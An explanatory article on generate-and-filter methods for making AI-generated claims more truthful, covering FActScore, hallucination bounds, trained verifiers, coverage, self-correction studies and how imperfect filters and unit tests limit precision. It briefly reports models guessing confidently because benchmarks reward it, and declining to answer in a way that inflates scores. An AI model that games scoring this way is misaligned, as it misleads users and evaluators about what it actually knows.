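# Generate-and-filter methods for improving the truthfulness of AI-generated claims

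## What does it mean to generate claims and filter out the false ones?

A generate-and-filter system proposes statements, tests each one, and keeps only those that pass. The aim is for the statements it keeps to be true more often than the statements it proposes. In current systems the proposer is usually a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text how writing tends to continue and can answer questions on this basis. The test varies much more. It can be a search of an encyclopaedia, a second language model, a program that checks proofs, a laboratory experiment or a human reader's judgement. Researchers apply the design to factual prose, mathematical proofs and scientific hypotheses.

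Suppose someone asks a language model for ten facts about a moderately well-known film producer. The model returns ten short sentences covering the producer's birthplace, year of birth, some films, an award and an early job. Six are true and four are false, and nothing in the wording distinguishes them. A second program checks each sentence against the producer's encyclopaedia article and deletes any that the article does not support. It deletes three of the false sentences but keeps the fourth, because the article contains the same mistake. It also deletes the true sentence about the early job, because the article does not mention that job. The user receives six sentences, five of which are true.

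The language model here is the *generator*, each of its ten sentences is a *candidate claim*, and the program that looks things up is the *filter*, or verifier. The false sentence that the filter accepted is a *false positive*, and the true sentence that it rejected is a *false negative*. The *base rate* is the share of candidates that were true before filtering, here six of ten. The *precision* is the share of accepted claims that are true, here five of six. The filter has raised the share of true sentences from 60 to 83 percent but lost one true sentence. The outcome depends on the base rate as well as the filter's errors, so a filter that works well for a famous subject can work badly for an obscure one.

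The producer is invented, but real checks run into the same errors. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three systems write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into short statements containing one piece of information each, a step called claim decomposition, and looked for each statement in Wikipedia. Biographies averaged between 26 and 41 statements, depending on the system. Splitting was necessary because the same sentence often contains both true and false material. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40 percent of sentences mixed supported and unsupported statements. Wikipedia supported 42.5 percent of the statements from InstructGPT, 58.3 percent of those from ChatGPT, and 71.5 percent of those from PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. These systems are years old, so the percentages are no guide to current ones. Min and colleagues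 call the share of supported statements "factual precision", but in the vocabulary above it is a base rate, because no filter had yet removed anything.

They then rechecked thirty PerplexityAI statements that the annotators had marked as unsupported. The annotators were wrong about three of them. One statement said that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*, which Wikipedia's page on the newspaper confirms but its page on Arbore does not mention. Another seven statements were marked unsupported mainly because a page did not mention something that it presumably would have if it were true. It is reasonable to infer that such statements are false, but the omission does not prove it. One statement credited a film-maker with several awards for a film that had won him only one. The annotators caught this error from a table in Wikipedia, but they would have missed it if they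 had read only the article's main text, which makes the same error.

### Truthfulness, honesty and faithfulness

Min and colleagues tested whether a given source supported a statement, not whether the statement was true, reasoning that sources conflict and readers have to settle on one they trust. Agreement with a source document is called *faithfulness*, and a claim can be faithful but false if its source is wrong. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), an analysis of such errors, opens with an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

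Truthfulness also differs from honesty. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful system as one whose statements are true and an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes. It calls a system "undeluded" if its beliefs are true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but honesty alone is not enough. The paper gives the example of a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false.

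Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI, for two reasons. First, people can check whether a program's statement is true without settling what it would mean for the program to believe something. Second, training that rewarded both honesty and some useful falsehood could produce a system that believes the falsehood and would therefore pass every test of honesty.

Filters differ in which of these properties they test. Comparing a claim with a document tests faithfulness, while measuring the generator's confidence in its own claim tests something closer to honesty. Either can substitute for a test of truth, but only to the extent that the document is accurate or the generator is more confident in true claims than in false ones.

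Evans and colleagues point out that a system can also meet all three standards trivially, because one that has no beliefs and makes no statements is truthful, honest and undeluded. They want developers to raise both the probability that what a system states is true and the probability that it would state a given truth if asked. FActScore measures only the first. ChatGPT declined to write 14 percent of the biographies and InstructGPT less than 1 percent, and Min and colleagues presume that declining helped ChatGPT's score.

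### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Part of the explanation is pretraining, in which a model fits the statistics of its training text. A model easily learns the regular form of sentences about birthdays, but the dates follow no pattern. If it hasn't learned a person's birthday, it still produces sentences of that form, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a lower bound on such errors for arbitrary facts like birthdays. The bound applies to calibrated models, meaning roughly those that assign probabilities matching the frequencies in the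 text. Their rate of false statements should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors. The later paper extends it to errors in general by using the model's own probabilities to classify statements drawn from an even mixture of valid statements and errors. The model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misclassifying these statements. A program could still avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would fit the training text very poorly. The argument also does not predict errors on facts that recur often in the training text, or on systematic matters such as arithmetic.

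According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a model choosing between two candidate answers can also favour the one that appears more often in its training text, even when the evidence in the question points to the other. The link between rarity and error also appears in the biographies, where the share of ChatGPT's statements that were supported fell from 80 percent for the most common subjects to 16 percent for the rarest. Encyclopaedias presumably contain less about rare subjects too, so a filter that depends on them would have the least evidence where the generator errs most.

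Later stages of training could in principle teach a model not to answer when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that reports its uncertainty.

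### What happens after a rejection

Deleting sentences, as in the film producer example, is one of several ways to use a filter. Another is to *reject and resample*, where the generator keeps producing complete answers until one passes or it reaches a set limit. This suits tasks with a definite goal, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. But each extra attempt is another chance for the filter to accept a wrong answer.

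Other systems produce a fixed number of candidates, score each one, and return the one with the highest score. *V-STaR* (2024) calls this "Best-of-k". Ranking is convenient when scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other, because it needs no minimum score. But these systems always return a candidate, even when every candidate is wrong.

Deleting individual claims works best on long answers, where discarding the whole text over one wrong date would be wasteful. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) describes a method that lets the operator choose a target error rate in advance. The method scores every claim, uses calibration examples to set a minimum score, and removes the claims that fall below it. Removing claims can damage the remaining text, because some claims depend on others. Some of the statements that Min and colleagues' annotators set aside as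 irrelevant depended on earlier statements found to be unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

A system can also *revise after criticism*. The filter explains what is wrong with a claim instead of only rejecting it, and the generator rewrites the claim to address the objection. The rewritten claim needs its own check, since the revision can introduce a new error. Finally, a system can *abstain*, which is sensible when no candidate passes. Many systems combine these options, for instance by resampling a few times and then abstaining.

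### What a filter consults

Kalai and colleagues also asked several models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. Current models may well count better, but the example is useful for comparing filters.

The simplest filter uses *the generator itself*, either by asking it to grade its own answer or by asking the question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Checking for agreement would have worked on the birthday question, where three attempts gave three different dates. It could have failed on the letter count, because a wrong answer passes the check if the model keeps repeating it. Using *another model* helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes, but the other models also miscounted the letters.

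*Stored text*, such as an encyclopaedia or the web, comes from outside the model and is a natural source for checking birthdays and dissertation titles. It fails when the text lacks the needed information, as with Arbore, or is wrong, as with the bees. A language model often does the reading. Min and colleagues automated their check by retrieving passages and having a model decide whether they support each statement. They report an error below 2 percent in a system's overall score. Wrong verdicts on individual statements can cancel out in that score, so the figure doesn't measure the filter's accuracy on individual claims.

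A short program can determine the number of Ds conclusively. Proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a formal proof, can do the same for much of mathematics. A correct proof checker is a *sound checker*, meaning that it never accepts a false instance of the exact statement it checks. However, someone has to put the claim into a form that the program can process, and the formal statement may differ from the one that person had in mind.

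For claims about nature, the filter can be an *experiment*. An experiment is the clearest case of an external test, which is a test whose outcome depends on the world rather than on the generator, its training data or a similar model. Experiments are usually slow and expensive.

The remaining option is to have *people* check the claims. Min and colleagues paid freelancers 15 to 25 dollars an hour, or about 4 dollars per biography. Two annotators who labelled the same material agreed on 88 to 96 percent of it, depending on the system that generated it. However, people are rarely an independent source of evidence. These annotators relied on Wikipedia, so they could correct a careless reading of an article but could not catch an error repeated throughout Wikipedia.

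### From DENDRAL to trained verifiers

The generate-and-filter design is much older than language models. In the 1970s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, described problem solving as generate-and-test. In their account, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and solving it means generating something that passes the test. They stressed that having a test for solutions does not give you a way to generate them. For example, checkmate is easy to recognise, but no known procedure generates only winning moves.

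DENDRAL, a chemistry program that a Stanford group began in 1965, had already applied the idea to science. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes the program's task as finding the most plausible structure of an organic molecule from its mass spectrum, which records the fragments the molecule breaks into when bombarded with electrons. DENDRAL's generator could list every arrangement of the given atoms that the rules of chemical bonding allow, and the paper compares it to a generator of legal moves in chess. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, also describe a planner that used chemical knowledge to rule out whole families of structures in advance. A tester called PREDICTOR then worked out what spectrum each remaining candidate should produce, so that chemists could compare the prediction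 with the laboratory spectrum.

DENDRAL's designers proved that its generating algorithm produced every possible structure exactly once. A chemist could therefore be confident that the right answer was on the list unless one of the stated constraints had removed it. Language models come with no such guarantee, and a filter cannot select a true claim that the generator never produces. Even with DENDRAL's complete generator, the constraints did not always leave one answer. In a demonstration that Lindsay and colleagues reproduce, ten pieces of information about a compound with twelve carbon atoms still left 47 possible structures.

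With language models, researchers began to train the filter itself. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used models from the GPT-3 family and 8,500 school arithmetic problems. They trained one model to write solutions and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They used these samples to train a separate model, the verifier, to estimate how likely a solution was to be correct. For a new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved performance about as much as making the generator thirty times bigger.

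The verifier had weaknesses that a proof checker does not have. Its training labels depended only on the final number, so a solution with faulty reasoning counted as correct if it reached the right number. Because a small verifier worked well with a large generator, Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the argument. When they gave the smaller of their two verifiers more solutions to choose from, results improved up to about 400 per problem and then began to decline. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly, which a wide enough search eventually finds.

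## Why might checking a claim be easier than producing a true one?

Cobbe and colleagues' system wrote 100 solutions to a problem and kept one. This helps only if at least one solution is right and the filter recognises right answers more reliably than the generator produces them. Researchers call the probability that at least one candidate is right *coverage*, and the filter's advantage over the generator the *generation–verification gap*.

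### Coverage

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so coverage, the chance of at least one success, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A generator that is right 2 percent of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in 35 attempts, and about an 87 percent chance in 100. On average, 100 attempts contain only two right answers, which the filter still has to find.

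*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, for models that are now old. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time resolved 43 percent with one attempt. Some much weaker models gained proportionally more. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27 percent of the problems in a mathematics test with one attempt and 57 percent with 10,000. But no Pythia model solved any of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

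Coverage can also include lucky guesses when answers are short. A program that guessed two-digit numbers at random would almost certainly hit any two-digit answer within 10,000 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions that had reached the answer marked as correct on school arithmetic problems, and found valid reasoning in more than 90 percent. But those solutions came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a far more capable model than Pythia-160M, so Pythia's 57 percent coverage may include more lucky guesses.

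The formula gives the wrong result if p is an average over many problems. Suppose a model has a 4 percent chance of solving half the problems in a test on each attempt, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 2 percent, so the formula predicts 87 percent coverage after 100 attempts. Actual coverage is 49 percent, and it can never exceed 50 percent. The same gaps in the model's ability affect every attempt at a problem, so one failure makes the next more likely. In this sense real samples are not independent, even when the model makes each attempt without seeing the others.

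Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on 128 mathematics problems. Coverage followed the formula on each individual problem, but the average over all the problems rose more slowly because the models had a tiny chance of success on some of them. For example, if every problem had a success probability of one half, fewer than one in a million would remain unsolved after 20 attempts. If the probabilities were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), or almost 5 percent after 20.

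Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems with success probability p on a single attempt behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero, the share still unsolved after k attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). A smaller b means more of the problems are very hard. When b is one half, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

Even high coverage is of little use without a good filter. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000, its coverage on the mathematics test rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. They tried selecting answers by majority vote, with a model trained to score them, and with a combination of the two. The best method's accuracy rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. Majority voting cannot pick out a correct answer that the model reaches only once in a thousand attempts.

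### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Sudoku is similar. Filling in the grid may require a long search, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and block. Computer scientists know a fast way to check sudoku grids of any size but no fast way to solve them, and most believe that none exists.

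Software can have the same advantage, because a computer may need only seconds to run tests on a program that took days to write. But tests examine only some inputs, and they can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that some open problems in research mathematics require an object that is hard to find and easy to check, but most require a general proof.

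A problem may be easy to check in principle without a particular model being able to check it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore define the generation–verification gap by what filtering achieves. For a generator f and a filter g,

gap(f, g) = accuracy of f's answers after g has filtered them − accuracy of f's answers before filtering.

With a filter that accepts or rejects, the gap is precision minus base rate, averaged over the questions. In the film producer example, it is 83 − 60, or 23 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. The producer's list could have improved by at most 40 points, so its relative gap is 58 percent. The relative gap is useful for strong generators, since one that is already 99 percent accurate can gain only one point.

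In one set of experiments, researchers sampled 128 answers to each question and had a model judge each one. On two mathematics tests, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers with nearly every checking method. Medium and large models gained when the method required them to reason before giving a verdict. With some methods, the relative gain grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining. When one model judged another's answers, a stronger judge increased the gain and a stronger generator reduced it, presumably because a better generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

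Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles and told them how to check a solution. Filtering helped only the largest models. Qwen-2 72B produced correct grids 8.8 percent of the time, and filtering by the same model raised this to 25.8 percent. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 2.1 percent of the time, and its own filtering did not help. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but little checked sudoku. The smaller models failed at a check that a short ordinary program could have done without error.

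### A bound on generation errors

The link that Kalai and colleagues found between generating errors and misclassifying them gives a general reason to expect generation to be harder. To produce a valid answer, a model must in effect avoid every invalid one, so generating well requires an implicit ability to classify. The exact theorem adds two corrections to the rough factor of two. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Then

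generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ.

The classifier accepts a statement if the model would write it with probability greater than 1/|E|. The classification error is the classifier's error rate on the even mixture, in which valid statements follow the training distribution and every error in E is equally likely. The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution. It is usually small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could improve its fit just by rescaling its probabilities.

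The proof handles the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the classifier accepts a tenth of all possible errors, the model gives each of those errors a probability above 1/|E|, so it must write one of them at least a tenth of the time. If the classifier rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. Apart from the discrepancy δ, the missing probability goes to other rejected statements. The valid ones among these can receive at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem. For birthdays, the correction |V|/|E| is below 1 percent.

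The factor of 2 puts the two error rates on a common scale, because a classifier that guesses on an even mixture of true and false claims is wrong half the time, whereas a generator can be wrong every time. It does not mean that checking is twice as easy as generating. For questions with two possible answers, one of them right, the corresponding bound has a factor of 1. The theorem also allows for cases where neither task is feasible. If a birthday never occurs in the training text, the model can neither state it nor recognise it, so filtering with the same model does not help.

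The errors a filter must catch are also harder to detect than those given to the classifier in the theorem. The classifier's errors are chosen at random, but the filter's come from the generator, which tends to write errors to which it assigns high probability. A filter based on the same probabilities would accept many of them.

The theorem does not cap the accuracy of a filtered system either. A program that always answers "I don't know" escapes the bound because its probabilities do not match those of the training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful program that also escapes it, by answering from a database and a calculator and declining all other questions. A language model can escape it in the same way if a filter withholds its doubtful answers.

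### Recalling a fact and recognising it

People often recognise a name on a list that they could not have recalled. A language model might likewise find it easier to check an answer than to produce one, but it draws on the same training for both. Song and colleagues expected that a model which had not learned a fact would be no better at checking it than at producing it, and tested this on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen-2 72B answered 41 percent correctly. Filtering its own answers changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the smaller Qwen-2 models did no better.

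Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, reached a different result by controlling what the models had learned. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. The models consistently learned to tell whether a proposed answer was right before they learned to produce it. With enough training, this gap usually closed. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

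Davidson and colleagues then tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on stock-index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When little had been written about an event, the models could neither state nor check the result. With more coverage, they could check results they could not state, and with even more, they could do both. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of altered ones. Greater reasoning effort did not close the gap between stating and checking.

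If those rates also applied to GPT 5.4's own answers, filtering would raise the share of correct scores from 50 to 87 percent. The rates may differ, though, because the researchers supplied the altered scores. The model may be more likely to accept a wrong score that it produced itself, since it already favours that score. Davidson and colleagues did not test models that generate many answers and choose among them.

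They suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the Qwen models had already learned the facts thoroughly. This is plausible for the 41 percent of questions that the largest model got right. For the rest, the lack of a gap would require that the model had learned most of the facts too poorly even to recognise them. The two studies also measured different things. Song and colleagues tested how well models judged their own answers, which is closer to what a generate-and-filter system does, although their models date from 2024.

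Checking from memory is especially unreliable for facts that change. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new ones. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this problem with the American singles chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the stated position in a neighbouring week than one picked at random from the top ten. A filter that checks from memory is likely to let outdated claims through.

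### Combining weak filters

If one filter is unreliable, several together may do better. Song and colleagues accepted an answer only if it passed three checks, all performed by the same model. For the largest Qwen-2 model, each check alone improved accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and the three together improved it by 3.65. For the smallest, combining them was slightly worse than using the best one alone, because the other two had almost no value.

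*Weaver*, a 2025 paper by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, replaces unanimity with a weighted score. It estimates each judge's reliability largely from the pattern of agreement among judges, so it needs few labelled answers. Giving a poor judge little weight avoids the problem seen with the smallest Qwen-2 model.

Combining filters helps less when they share mistakes, and even filters from different companies may share some. Davidson and colleagues found that the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, each more than 90 percent accurate on stock-index values, failed together more than twice as often as expected by chance.

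### Can a model correct itself?

If checking is easier than generating, an even simpler system might work, in which a model reviews its own answer and fixes any mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, common-sense and multi-step factual questions, and found that accuracy generally fell when the models had no outside feedback. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but Huang and colleagues pointed out that those studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

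Self-correction is hard for a model that is already accurate. Suppose a fraction *a* of its answers are right, and revision makes a fraction *d* of the right answers wrong and corrects a fraction *r* of the wrong ones. Revision helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ad*. A model that is 95 percent accurate must therefore correct wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. Mistakes matter less in filtering many samples, because rejecting one right answer does little harm when others remain. This may be why Song and colleagues found gains in mathematics where Huang and colleagues found losses.

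Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argues that something other than the language model should do the checking. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them, and its criticism of its own attempts did not help. Results improved when a conventional program did the checking, but the content of the program's feedback made little difference. Most of the improvement came from asking GPT-4 repeatedly until the program recognised a correct colouring.

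The group's 2024 proposal, LLM-Modulo, builds on this. A language model proposes a plan, and a set of critics checks it. Some critics are sound programs that test hard requirements, such as whether each action is possible at that point in the plan. Others, which may be language models, assess softer criteria such as style. A controller collects the objections and prompts the model for another plan. This repeats until a plan passes every critic or the attempts run out. The language model can also help people write down the rules the critics use.

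An accepted plan is then certain to meet the hard requirements as written, but the written rules may still describe the world incorrectly. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) lists the proposal among systems with imperfect verifiers, whose false positives limit how accurate resampling can be.

The evidence on the other side comes from models trained specifically to check. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored. To stop the verifier from inventing faults, the company also trained a model to check whether the faults it reported were real. It then rewarded the proof generator both for good proofs and for accurate assessments of its own work. DeepSeek reports that the system scored 118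 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, when it had enough computing time to write many proofs and check each one many times.

This result is compatible with the earlier failures because Huang and colleagues and Kambhampati's group tested general-purpose models from 2023 that had no comparable training in checking. DeepSeek's result shows that such training can succeed for competition proofs, with human experts supplying the initial standard of correctness. It does not extend to recalled facts, which a model cannot check by working through an argument. The trained verifier, however accurate, can also still accept errors, so it cannot provide the guarantee Kambhampati's group wants, that an accepted plan meets its stated requirements.

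## How true are the claims that pass an imperfect filter?

When few candidates are true, even a fairly accurate filter can accept more false claims than true ones. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 claims, 50 of them true, and a filter accepts 95 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. On average it accepts 47.5 of the 50 true claims and 95 of the 950 false ones, so a third of the accepted claims are true.

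In general, let p be the base rate, t the share of true claims that the filter accepts, and f the share of false claims that it accepts. A fraction pt of all candidates are both true and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f are false and accepted. Therefore

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This is an instance of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, which here is that the claim passed the filter. The calculation is easier with odds, because passing multiplies the odds that a claim is true by t/f. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 19 and t/f is 9.5, so the odds after passing are 1 to 2.

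The filter's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its precision. It gives the right verdict on 90 percent of candidates, yet most of what it accepts is false. A program that rejected everything would be right 95 percent of the time. For this reason, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* against judging filters by accuracy when true solutions are rare. The table shows how precision changes with the base rate when t is 95 percent.

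| Base rate | Precision if f = 10% | Precision if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 70% | 96% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

For most accepted claims to be true, f must be below pt/(1 − p). This limit is 5 percent when the base rate is 5 percent, and just under 1 percent when the base rate is 1 percent. *NOVA* (2026) applies the same condition to systems that search for new knowledge over many rounds. As new true claims become rarer among the candidates, a filter with a fixed f eventually accepts more false claims than new true ones.

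If a second filter has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, it multiplies the odds that an accepted claim is true by 9.5 again, which raises precision from 33 to 83 percent. Together, the two filters still keep 90 percent of the true claims. But if the second filter makes the same errors as the first, it accepts everything the first accepted, and precision stays at 33 percent. The errors may also overlap only partly. If half of the 95 false claims that pass the first filter would pass any filter of that kind, at least 47.5 false claims remain alongside at most 47.5 true ones, so no number of these filters can raise precision above 50 percent.

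### Resampling until something passes

Now suppose the three rates stay the same, but the generator answers a single question repeatedly until the filter accepts an answer. Each attempt has a 4.75 percent chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 9.5 percent chance of producing a wrong one that passes. These chances don't change after a rejection, so the accepted answer is twice as likely to be wrong as right, however many attempts it takes.

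Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for a fixed budget. If s is the chance that the filter accepts any one candidate, then

chance of returning a right answer within N attempts = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

With ten attempts, the system in the example returns a right answer 26 percent of the time, a wrong answer 52 percent of the time, and nothing the remaining 22 percent. With fifty attempts, it almost always returns an answer, and a third of its answers are right. More attempts make the system return nothing less often, but they cannot raise the share of right answers above the precision.

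Lu, Teehan and colleagues compared this limit with actual resampling in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). They paired each of 12 models as a generator with each of the 12 as a filter, and allowed up to ten attempts per problem. Precision minus base rate predicted the improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three, as the formula implies.

If a system instead returns the highest-scoring candidate, its accuracy with enough samples approaches the precision among candidates with the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than the precision among all acceptable candidates. Iyengar found both cases using the combined score from *Weaver*. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions,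 the top-scoring answer was right about 43 percent of the time, and a single judge's verdict did better.

So far p has been the same for every attempt. When questions vary in difficulty, precision falls as attempts continue, because the easy questions drop out. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on programming problems. In their model, 58 percent of problems are easy and the rest are hard. The generator solves easy problems 87 percent of the time and hard ones 13 percent of the time. The filter accepts every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones.

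With these numbers, 84 percent of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct. Most easy problems are then finished, and only 17 percent of the remaining problems are easy. Although the filter's error rates stay the same, precision falls to 58 percent on the second attempt and 42 percent on the third, and then approaches 37 percent, the figure for hard problems alone. If the system continues until every problem has an accepted program, 72 percent of the accepted programs are correct.

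### Unit tests as filters

Stroebl and colleagues also measured these effects in real programs. They used HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, with each problem's original tests as the filter and an extended set of tests, HumanEval+, as a proxy for correctness. They sampled at least 200 programs per problem from each model and checked how many of those that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones.

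Weaker models had more false positives among their accepted programs. For a problem that required a function returning only the positive numbers in a list, CodeGen-6B wrote one that also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Some models could never match GPT-4o by resampling, because GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt was higher than the share of their accepted programs that were correct.

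The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted but incorrect program a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even with free computing time. This is because an attempt is worth making only if the precision on that attempt is above C/(1 + C), where C is the penalty for an error. For a penalty of 4, the threshold is 80 percent, which only the first attempt meets in the model with easy and hard problems. For a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91 percent, and the best policy is to make no attempts.

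These results depend on the tests as well as the models. On 70 of the 150 problems analysed, fewer than 90 percent of accepted programs were correct. The difference between weak and strong models was larger on those problems, so better tests would remove much of that difference. For the Code Llama and Command models, false positives rose only slowly as attempts increased, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why false positives rose sharply for Llama-3.1-70B but not for these models.

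Iyengar reanalysed the same programs in October 2026 and found that the tests were worse at catching the errors of stronger models. The share of wrong programs that passed, f, ranged from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had instead measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. The two findings are compatible, although they look like opposites because "false positive rate" is a common name for both measures. Stronger models also have a higher base rate, so a larger share of their accepted programs can be correct even when f is higher. Suppose a weak model is right 10 percent of the time with an f of 1.5 percent, and a strong one is right 90 percent of the time with an f of 31 percent. If the tests accept every correct program, precision is 88 percent for the weak model and 97 percent for the strong one.

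Since the programs were the same, Iyengar's analysis does not show how newer models behave. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from newer models, including three sizes of Qwen3. They used 15 models both to solve problems and to judge solutions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. With stronger generators, the judges rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of the right ones. A weaker generator can therefore gain more from the same filter, as Song and colleagues also found. With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering closed about three quarters of the performance gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B. This is less discouraging for weak models than the HumanEval result, though the two Gemma2 models come from the same family and the gap did not close completely.

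A filter that gives scores has an advantage over a pass-or-fail test here because its operator can change the threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 scoring models that Iyengar examined let through more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the 8B version. When he set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90 percent of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would produce. An operator who changes the generator should therefore measure the filter's error rates again.

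### How many reviews does one true claim cost?

In research, accepted claims often go to an expert for a final check. Dividing the number of accepted claims by the number of true ones among them gives the reviews needed for each true claim found. Nie and colleagues write it as

reviews per true claim = 1 + (1 − p)f / (pt).

The number of candidates an expert must read, on average, to find each true one is 1 divided by the precision. In the opening example, that number is three with the filter and 20 without it. If the base rate were 1 percent, the filter would reduce the number from 100 to about 11.

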